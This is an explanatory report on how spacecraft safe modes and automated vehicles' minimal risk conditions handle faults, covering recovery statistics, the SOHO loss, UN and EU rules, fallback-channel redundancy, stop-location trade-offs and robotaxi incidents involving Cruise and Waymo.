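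Recovery from safe mode takes about 56 hours on average. Under a single Weibull distribution, 71.5% of recoveries finish within 72 hours, compared with 74.5% under a mixture of two distributions. The mixture fits the data better, and in it about one recovery in twenty belongs to a narrow cluster at around nine days.

Based on these means, safe mode takes up about 1% of mission time, since 56 hours is 2.3 days and 2.3/245 is 0.0095. This excludes the time before anyone discovers the event and the time needed to restore normal operations. If the ground team makes contact every three days, an event at a random moment goes unnoticed for a day and a half on average. Adding this and another 12 hours to restore operations brings the loss to 4.3 days per event, or nearly 2% of mission time.

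Mission planners also need to know how much time an unlucky mission could lose. Pujari and colleagues used the same contact interval and restoration time to simulate a proposed six-year Mars orbiter mission. At the 99.7th percentile, their three models gave losses of 3.7% to 3.9% of mission time, or 82 to 85 days.

The results depend on several simplifying assumptions:

- One safe-mode entry never leads to another, which excludes cascading events.
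- Every event is independent and comes from the same population, whatever the spacecraft or the phase of its mission.
- The recovery times omit Galileo, whose recoveries could take weeks.
- The analysis makes no correction for quiet periods that were still in progress when the data ended.

Leaving out Galileo matters most for the longest outages. Under the single-Weibull model, the probability that a recovery takes 23 days or more is less than three in a million, yet Galileo had at least two such recoveries in its first two years. The model may suit typical recoveries, but planners should not use it to rule out very long ones.

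### Repeated entries

The assumption that events are independent looks doubtful for Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in 2009. Its computer unexpectedly rebooted on 23 February, and the orbiter entered safe mode for the fifth time since its launch in August 2005. That is about one entry every eight months, close to the average in the database. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself into Precautionary Mode* (2009) suggests that a cosmic ray might have caused a false voltage reading lasting 9 microseconds, long enough to trigger the reboot. Engineers soon raised the data rate more than 10,000-fold from an initial 40 bits per second and expected recovery to take at least a few days.

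The orbiter entered safe mode three more times by 26 August, at intervals averaging about two months. Its computer rebooted in June, the orbiter switched to its backup computer in early August, and another reboot followed on 26 August. JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* (2009) reports that the team still did not know the root cause. The team had programmed the orbiter to save engineering data frequently to memory that would survive a reboot, hoping to see what happened just before the next reboot. Safe mode had kept the orbiter healthy each time but could not stop the fault from recurring.

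Two safe-mode entries can also share an external cause. Juno, a solar-powered spacecraft in orbit around Jupiter, entered safe mode about an hour before its 71st close pass on 4 April 2025 and again 45 minutes after the pass. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) reports early evidence that the cause was the planet's intense radiation belts, which the spacecraft was crossing at the time. The Weibull model does not account for the spacecraft's location, so it puts the chance of a second entry within an hour and three-quarters at only about 0.1%.

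Juno entered safe mode twice during its April flyby of Jupiter. Both times, it rebooted its computer, switched off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as designed. It had unexpectedly entered safe mode only twice before since reaching Jupiter in 2016, and it regained full capability after all four entries. The instruments stayed off for the rest of the April flyby, so Juno missed the observations planned for that period.

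### When recovery is the dangerous step

In June 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, after it entered safe mode three times in less than six hours. In their joint investigation report, NASA/ESA (1998) found no fault on board. Errors by the ground team had disabled part of the safe mode, and the team's attempts to recover from safe mode sent the spacecraft out of control.

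SOHO normally kept one axis pointed at the Sun and used three gyroscopes to measure its roll around that axis. Safe mode used gyro A to control the roll, gyro B triggered an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast, and the main computer normally used gyro C. To reduce wear, a command sequence had stopped gyro A after a calibration. Onboard software could restart it when safe mode began, but an earlier change to the sequence had left out the command that enabled this function. Gyro A therefore stayed off, and safe mode had no true measurement of roll.

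Another faulty sequence left gyro B on the wrong setting, so it showed 20 times the actual roll rate. This false reading triggered safe mode at 7:16 p.m. Eastern time on 24 June. The team corrected the setting but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. They began recovery about two hours later and moved SOHO to the next control mode, in which the computer also used gyro A.

The computer was still correcting for the drift that gyro A shows when it spins. With the gyro stopped, the correction looked like a slow roll, and the thrusters fired to cancel this nonexistent movement, which made SOHO actually roll. Less than a minute later, at 10:35 p.m., gyro B, which now worked correctly, triggered safe mode again.

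Gyro A now showed no roll, while gyro B showed a changing roll. The team concluded that B was faulty and switched it off, which also removed the alarm. During the next recovery the thrusters set SOHO rolling again, and this time they kept firing until the spacecraft had tilted more than five degrees away from the Sun. Safe mode began for the third time at 12:38 a.m., but it could not stabilise the spacecraft without a working roll measurement, and the team lost contact five minutes later.

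The team had more time than they used. SOHO was designed to stay in safe mode for at least 48 hours, and its panels still faced the Sun after it entered safe mode the second time. NASA/ESA concluded that checking whether gyro A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the loss. The operating script required this check and a review of the last three sets of telemetry from before safe mode, which SOHO had stored, but the team did neither. The control room had no convenient way to display the stored data, a problem first reported in 1994.

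The team was under pressure to hurry because its schedule had no spare time and one of the engineers who knew the spacecraft best was also dealing with simulator discrepancies and a request from a scientist. A similar shortcut in March had led from one safe-mode entry to another without lasting damage, which gave the team false confidence. The team also switched off gyro B without convening the review board that standard procedure required before anyone declared a key component faulty.

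Speed is a poor measure of a recovery's success. SOHO's team began each attempt within hours and made the situation worse. Galileo's team spent 23 days on its first recovery and returned the spacecraft to its planned work. A team can safely hurry, as Galileo's team planned to do for Gaspra, if it has established the cause and checked the equipment that recovery depends on.

SOHO survived, partly because of its orbit. Engineers thought its solar panels were receiving too little sunlight to generate power, but ESA reported that they might receive more as SOHO moved around the Sun. By December, all its instruments were working again. ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) notes that the spacecraft no longer had a backup for measuring roll, which made future recoveries riskier.

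### Manoeuvres that cannot wait

To enter orbit around a planet, a spacecraft must fire its engine at a particular time to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it enters safe mode instead and waits for instructions from Earth, they will arrive too late and it will fly past. When Cassini was at Saturn, its signals took more than an hour to reach Earth, and a command in reply took as long again.

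During such critical events, JPL reverses its usual priorities and ranks completing the manoeuvre above the safety of the spacecraft. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA study, also counts landing and payload separation among the events that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals. The spacecraft must be fail-operational until the event is over, which means its software must restore whatever function the manoeuvre needs and continue, with backup equipment if necessary. According to NASA, a spacecraft with one computer may have to restart it during the event, while one with several may ignore the failed computer and use the others.

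False alarms also become more dangerous. In ordinary flight, an unnecessary safe-mode entry interrupts some observations, but during orbit insertion it could end the mission. Engineers may therefore disable certain monitors or responses during the event, but this also removes their protection against real faults. JPL recommends keeping fault protection enabled throughout the mission as a general goal and allows exceptions for critical events. For alarms with severe consequences, it also calls for agreement between independent sensors before the software acts.

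Electric propulsion creates a more gradual version of the problem. These engines push so gently that they may have to run for weeks or months, and safe mode switches them off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that the missed thrust can end a mission, depending on the time and fuel left, and that the danger is greatest when the spacecraft must perform a manoeuvre at a particular point, such as a flyby. Suspending safe mode for months would leave the spacecraft unprotected for much of its journey, so designers look for routes that can tolerate an interruption. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses the statistics of Imken and colleagues to do this. In its example, about 90% of the possible missed-thrust scenarios involve a single interruption, and the method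 tests interruptions near the beginning, middle and end of the route.

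## The minimal risk condition in automated vehicles

Shutting down at once may be more dangerous for a car that cannot finish its trip than carrying on with damaged equipment, as it may be for a spacecraft entering orbit. Unlike the spacecraft, the car can nearly always come to some kind of stop within seconds. Its designers have to decide where it should stop and make sure that enough of the car still works to get it there.

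### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a person or the automated driving system may bring a vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more simply as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The vehicle reaches this condition through a fallback, which is the response to a failure or to leaving the operational design domain. According to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, either a person takes over the driving or the system reaches the minimal risk condition by itself.

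Despite its name, the minimal risk condition is defined as requiring only a reduction in risk, not the lowest risk available. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can qualify if driving on would have been riskier, even if it passed an empty shoulder before stopping. The current edition of the definition gives no criteria for accepting a particular stop in a particular situation, a gap that *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019), an industry draft, pointed out in an earlier edition.

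In June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, approved its first rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two share a technical foundation and use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online archive of vehicle rules, reports that a late amendment to the global regulation replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table, and it lists the same change for Regulation No. 185. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, which better describes what SAE International's definition requires. The new wording also shifts attention from a particular manoeuvre to the condition in which the vehicle ends up.

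The UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the vehicle should be at a complete standstill with the parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. All of these can count, though the places differ greatly in risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International has noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, and this affects which stops manufacturers have to report.

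The rules divide automated driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, as a Level 3 system does, while an ADSF-2 feature must operate without one, even if there are people on board. The difference also matters when the vehicle has no fault. For example, under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an ADSF-1 feature could respond to a police officer's instruction by transferring control to the fallback user.

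Regulators have not settled whether the two classes should also differ in how they stop. A draft of the guidance implied that having a fallback user justified different standards. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE International objected in April 2026 and proposed requiring features of both classes to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. It also reports that experts recommended four days later that a related explanation be omitted because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences.

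### When the UN rules take effect

The two UN documents were made under different treaties. UN regulations under the 1958 Agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global technical regulations under the 1998 Agreement are templates, and each country decides whether and how to put them into domestic law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the 1998 Agreement matters because it includes the United States, China and Canada.

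Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, established the global regulation on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, states in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country should then start the process of adopting all or part of the text, or notify WP.29 in writing if it finds that it cannot.

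Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement, who adopt the regulation automatically unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force on the date of adoption, around the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said this was expected to take roughly one month, which does not match the timetable in the treaty notice. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

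The guidance may arrive after the regulation it explains. WP.29 will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The timing matters because the rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body that supports the global regulation, objected that the draft gave no objective way to measure this.

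Most people would expect a careful driver with a failing engine to try to reach the shoulder, but they may disagree about how far that driver should go with a failing brake. Under a European Commission guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain why they chose particular scenarios, and how many, to test the fallback response. This would show the regulator the manufacturer's reasoning but would not set a threshold for an acceptable stop.

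### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU has rules in force for vehicles that drive without a fallback user. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or between fixed points, and to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". It sets a stricter standard for the minimal risk manoeuvre, which must aim at minimising risks in traffic. A vehicle could therefore reach the condition even if its manoeuvre did not minimise those risks.

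The EU regulation also provides for an operator, who may sit in the vehicle or work remotely. The operator can ask the system to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator can ask the system to move it to a preferable location nearby, at no more than 6 km/h and with whatever performance remains. This helps if the first stop is in a poor place, but only over short distances, because 1.5 kilometres takes a quarter of an hour at this speed.

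The draft of the UN's global regulation was stricter about what a vehicle could do after a collision, requiring it to remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this assumed an agent would be close by, although emergency response times vary widely across the United States.

The European Commission amended its regulation in March 2026 as a step towards allowing valet-parking cars in unlimited numbers. A scheme had previously limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the definition of the minimal risk condition unchanged but added rules for using it in car parks. A valet-parking car must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. A brief positioning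 error that makes the car appear to have left its permitted area is not a sufficient reason to do so, and the car may continue once it has confirmed where it is.

The amendment caps the speed of valet parking at 30 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed stops in about two seconds, over about nine metres. Surrounding traffic is also slow, so stopping at once is usually adequate. The car may leave the minimal risk condition when a driver takes over in manual mode.

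### Keeping enough of the car working

When the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force, and can slow the car without electrical help by pressing the brake pedal hard enough. An automated driving system can act only through electrically controlled equipment, so if nobody on board has to be ready to drive, other equipment has to back up each essential function.

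In a common design, the main driving channel uses cameras, radar, laser scanners and a computer to recognise road users, predict their movements and plan a path. A monitor checks that the computer still responds, that its sensor data are plausible and that its planned path is free of obstacles. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it transfers control to a fallback channel, a separate computer designed to stop the car.

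In some designs, the main computer sends a stopping path to the fallback computer several times a second. If the main computer fails, the fallback computer follows the last path it received. That path becomes outdated as soon as the traffic changes. Braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds, which is long enough for a cyclist to enter the lane. The fallback computer therefore needs its own sensors, even if they can detect only large obstacles nearby.

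Both channels need to be able to brake and steer the car. Designers can add a second unit that builds up brake pressure, and an electric parking brake that holds the stopped car without power. A steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, so that it can still steer the car with reduced force if one set fails. Two electrical networks, each with a battery, can power the channels separately, but a switch between them has to open quickly if one network short-circuits, or the fault will drain both.

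An illustration with assumed figures shows why this separation matters. Suppose that each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that the car needs 108 seconds to reach a stopping place after the main channel fails. The chance that an independent fallback channel also fails during that time is:

(108 / 3,600) / 10,000 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

If one in a hundred main-channel failures also disables the fallback channel, perhaps because both depend on the same fuse, this common-cause failure is more than 3,000 times as likely as two independent faults coinciding. A second computer therefore adds much less safety than its own reliability suggests, unless designers also separate its power, cooling, software and sensors from those of the first.

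A fallback channel can also fail unnoticed because the car rarely uses it. If the car tests the channel only once every ten hours of driving, then when the main channel fails, the last test was on average five hours earlier. At the assumed failure rate, the chance that the fallback channel has already failed is about five in 10,000, well over a hundred times the chance that it fails during the manoeuvre. Testing it at the start of every trip, and during the trip where possible, reduces this risk with little effort.

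### Switching to a simpler controller

The main channel typically contains machine-learning software that is too complex to verify completely. A controller that only brakes and follows the lane is much simpler, and engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that it will stop the car without hitting an obstacle. The Simplex architecture combines the two. The complex controller drives as long as the simple one could still take over and stop the car safely, and a monitor makes the switch before that becomes impossible. Engineers also call this runtime assurance.

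In this approach, engineers calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can stop the car safely, rather than prove that the complex controller is correct. This set is related to the control-invariant set that Zheng and colleagues use to describe a safe state. Each time the monitor runs, it checks whether the car would still be in the set at the next opportunity to switch, even if the complex controller gave the worst possible command until then.

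Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The simple controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs about 24 metres to stop. Suppose that checking and switching take 0.3 seconds, during which the faulty main channel might accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor must switch while the gap is at least:

v × t + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b = 4.2 + 0.1 + 26.2 = 30.5 metres

Here v is the speed, t the delay, a the unwanted acceleration and b the braking deceleration. If the monitor waited until the gap was 24 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The extra six metres are necessary because nobody has fully verified the controller.

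The proof holds only if its assumptions are correct. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the same calculation gives 57 metres. Cars in towns often come closer than that to parked vehicles or queues, so a monitor that always assumed such poor grip would constantly interrupt normal driving. Always assuming good grip would make it switch too late on ice. The monitor therefore needs an estimate of the grip, which can also be wrong.

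The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it takes its list of obstacles from the main channel, it will miss any pedestrian the main channel misses. Separate sensors reduce this problem, but their readings can conflict, and a monitor that stops the car at every conflict will cause many spurious stops. The architecture works best against faults such as a planning error or a frozen computer, which leave the monitor with a reliable view of the road.

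Braking in the lane is easy to verify but leaves the car in traffic. Driving to a lay-by is usually better, but it requires much of the complex software that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Designers can reduce this conflict by using several levels of fallback. A damaged main channel keeps driving the car towards the lay-by as long as its remaining functions pass their checks, and the simple controller stays ready to brake in the lane at any point if the fault gets worse.

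### What each stop requires

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, classifies the manoeuvres and sets out how to decide which ones a vehicle can perform. It gives detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop (type 1) and an in-lane stop (type 2). A vehicle needs more working equipment to reach a better stopping place, as the following table shows.

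| Stopping place | What the vehicle does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes without following the lane | A brake channel and its power supply; steering that stays straight |
| In the lane | Brakes and follows the lane | Also steering control and an estimate of the lane's position |
| Shoulder | Drives on and changes lanes if necessary | Also sensing ahead, behind and to the side, indicators, and drive power or enough speed to coast |
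| Lay-by or parking place | Drives to a suitable space and parks | Nearly all driving functions, including positioning and drive power |

In every case, the parking brake must then hold the car, and the hazard lights need power as long as the car is stopped in traffic.

Stopping in a straight line suits low speeds and straight roads. On a bend of radius R, a car that brakes in a straight line over a distance d ends up about d²/2R to the side of its original path. On a bend with a 200-metre radius, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h ends up 19 centimetres off its path. From 50 km/h the distance is about 1.5 metres, enough to put part of a typical car into the next lane. On a motorway bend with a 900-metre radius, a car braking at the same rate from 130 km/h would end up nearly 15 metres off its path, so a car that may have to stop on such a road needs steering that still works after a fault.

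An in-lane stop keeps the car on its path but leaves it in the way of other traffic. To reach the shoulder, the car must also detect what is behind it. If it has slowed to 80 km/h while other drivers approach at 130 km/h, they close the gap by almost 14 metres every second. A lane change that takes five seconds therefore needs about 70 metres of clear road behind the car, plus a margin. A failed rear radar may rule out a move to the shoulder even if the car's forward sensors still work.

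Loss of drive power is less restrictive at first. A car coasting from 100 km/h with an average deceleration of 0.5 m/s² travels about 770 metres before it stops. It can often reach the shoulder if its steering and brakes have power from a source other than the failed part, but on a level road it cannot reach a lay-by 1.5 kilometres away.

*Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how the stop depends on both the fault and the road. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently to a stop. A slow shuttle in a town might halt immediately if its forward laser scanner is damaged. An immediate halt suits the shuttle better because it has lost more of its view of the road ahead and is less dangerous to other traffic when it stops.

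### Choosing where to stop

When a vehicle could stop in more than one place, the best one has the lowest total risk, counting both the drive there and the time spent standing there until someone retrieves the vehicle. Suppose a fault occurs on a road with no shoulder, 1.5 kilometres before a lay-by. At 50 km/h, the car needs 108 seconds to reach the lay-by. If it stops in its lane instead, it will stand there for 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, until a recovery crew arrives.

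Let D be the expected harm per second of driving with the fault, and S the expected harm per second of standing in the lane. Expected harm combines the probability of a crash with its severity. If the lay-by itself is safe, driving on is better when:

108 × D < 1,200 × S, or D/S < 11.1

The car should therefore continue unless driving with the fault is more than about 11 times as dangerous per second as standing in the lane. The threshold is high because the drive takes much less time than the wait. It changes considerably with the assumptions, as the following table shows.

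| Changed assumption | Driving on is better if D/S is below |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1 |
| The crew arrives after 5 minutes | 2.8 |
| The crew arrives after an hour | 33 |
| The car can drive at only 25 km/h | 5.6 |
| The lay-by has a tenth of the lane's risk per second, for the same 20 minutes | 10 |
| The car has a one-in-five chance of breaking down on the way and standing in the lane for 20 minutes | 8.9 |

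Recovery time has the greatest effect. A taxi company that can reach any of its cars within five minutes has much less reason to let a damaged car drive on than a private owner in the countryside does. The best response to the same fault in the same vehicle can therefore depend on who operates it.

Driving at 25 km/h halves the threshold because the trip takes twice as long, but it probably also reduces D. If the main danger is hitting an undetected obstacle, halving the speed roughly halves how often the car meets one and makes each impact less severe, so slowing down is worthwhile despite the longer drive. A slow car on a fast road may gain nothing if the main danger is a collision from behind.

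The type of fault largely determines D. A car that has lost only its spare computer drives as well as before, so D barely changes and the car should normally continue to the lay-by, although another fault would now be more serious. A car whose sensors can reliably detect obstacles only 15 metres ahead can travel at no more than 39 km/h if it is to stop within that distance, assuming it brakes at 4 m/s² and reacts instantly. At that speed, the trip to the lay-by takes 137 seconds and the threshold falls to 8.8. If the car cannot detect obstacles ahead at all, driving on for even a few seconds may be worse than stopping in the lane.

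S varies just as much from place to place. A driver who rounds a blind bend at 100 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop, so cannot stop in time if a faulty car has halted 50 metres beyond the bend. Driving another 100 metres at 50 km/h takes the faulty car about seven seconds and gives the other driver enough room. If the move halves S for a 20-minute wait, it is worthwhile even if driving with the fault is 80 times as dangerous per second as standing at the first spot. A car that can still follow its lane may therefore be able to reach a much better stopping place, even when it cannot get to a lay-by.

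## When a stopped vehicle is itself a hazard

Whether a car should stop in its lane or drive on to a lay-by depends on how dangerous it is to stand still. A stopped car can be a hazard, but operators treat the danger as negligible when their software cannot resolve a situation, reasoning that a car at rest cannot run into anyone. According to Waymo (2024), its system may stop the car if it determines that stopping is safest. The car then either resumes by itself or waits for staff to retrieve it.

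The argument that a stopped vehicle is a safe vehicle needs four premises:

1. The vehicle knows what is around and under it.
2. Other road users can avoid it.
3. Someone will soon move it.
4. Stops are isolated, so traffic and recovery crews can absorb each one.

### What is around and under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) later published two reviews it had commissioned, a legal one by the firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reviews' timelines and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope.

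The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian walked out against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

Until then, the automated driving system had tracked her correctly. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would enter its own path. Within a second of the first impact, the tracking became intermittent. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculates that this was the last moment when a braking command could have prevented the second impact. The system issued that command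 half a second later, after detecting an unidentified object on the road ahead.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper strikes her at 30 km/h, and the system records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to rest |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
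| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest for the second time |

The car set off again because of two errors. First, the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane. The software classified the impact by where nearby objects had been just before the collision. The laser scanners detected only the pedestrian's raised leg at that point, so the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not accept the position. Correcting either error would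 probably have kept the car still.

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. A check on the wheels stopped the car. Her body was resisting the car, one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software responded as it would to a mechanical problem. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

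Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so high fault-detection coverage would not have helped. The system responded as its designers had specified for a side impact, but that response was wrong in this situation.

The two analyses differ on whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Exponent is as critical as Koopman of what the car did next, stating that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

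Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified. The timing supports him, since staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, and according to interview notes one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet. But remote staff are not a reliable safeguard either. The remote assistance team described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise graded it accordingly for the first two hours. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing.

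A car that waits before pulling over blocks a lane. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis that had become stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over at once. Pulling over is normally the better minimal risk manoeuvre, as the comparison of stopping places showed, but that comparison assumed that the drive to the better place would not hurt anyone. That assumption is weakest after a collision, when the car's picture of its surroundings is least reliable.

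Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company as saying that, with the new software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The statement concerns one known crash, so it is weak evidence about other collisions that a car misreads. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased business.

Most of what the public knows about this crash comes from Cruise, the company responsible for it. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put the company in the best possible light. That is a reason to be cautious about whether the first impact was avoidable. There is less reason to doubt the account of the pull-over, because it damages Cruise and the company had little reason to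 invent it.

### Traffic behind a stopped car

A car that stops abruptly relies on the driver behind to brake in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car slows at 3 m/s², the second driver needs a gap of about 7 metres to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap must be about 21 metres. A driver following one second behind has a gap of about 14 metres, which is enough for the gentle stop but not for the hard one. A fallback system that has detected nothing ahead should therefore brake gently if it can.

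San Francisco officials complained of abrupt and inexplicable stops by robotaxis before California approved commercial services in August 2023 (Fortune, 2025). At a meeting on driverless cars that month, the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) asked the parties how many times a Cruise or Waymo vehicle had stopped unexpectedly in the city, and why.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower.

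These results do not support the fear that robotaxis constantly cause pile-ups by braking, but they do show that the benefit is smallest where the outcome depends on another driver. Waymo's overall crash rate was 32% of the human rate, while its rate of being struck from behind was 60% of the human rate. Such collisions therefore make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60/0.32 ≈ 1.9). Unexpected stops could explain this. But the same pattern would appear if Waymo's cars braked like any others, because careful driving prevents the crashes a car would have caused and can do less about a distracted driver behind it. The rates cannot show which explanation is right because they do not distinguish a car that had stood in a lane for a minute from one that had just slowed down.

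A stationary car can block road users even when they can see it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting. A police officer talking to Waymo took almost a minute to disengage the automated driving system, then drove the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

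SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that during a blackout on 20 December 2025, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had cut the power. A stopped car can do harm even if nobody hits it, and a delay this long can matter more to a patient than a minor collision would.

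### Waiting for somebody to move it

Waymo tells its passengers that if a car cannot continue on its own, a roadside assistance team will reach them "within a few minutes". In several cases, a police officer or firefighter moved the car instead.

On 30 August 2025, a burning car set fire to the grass beside Interstate 280, south of San Francisco, and the fire spread across the highway. The California Highway Patrol closed the highway in both directions. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the highway to an exit. A Waymo car with one passenger was among the stranded vehicles, and at first it tried to keep heading south.

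TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports that Waymo's remote assistance staff tried to help, but the car could not get past the stationary traffic. Resolving the problem took an emergency call, and a Highway Patrol officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes later (Blasting News, 2026). The only way out involved driving the wrong way along a motorway. Human drivers could do this because an officer told them to, but an automated driving system normally has to rule it out.

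TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car and move it out of traffic. Six is few for a company with more than 3,000 vehicles, but the count includes only the cases journalists could find. Blasting News reports that Waymo declined to give its own count.

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the December blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire engines and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). First responders said they had struggled to move the vehicles (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, warned that responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.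 One of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with the company (Briefly, *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*).

Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. The company blamed a surge in requests for remote assistance, which had also slowed the hotline for emergency services. It said it had since adjusted its driving system, given hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

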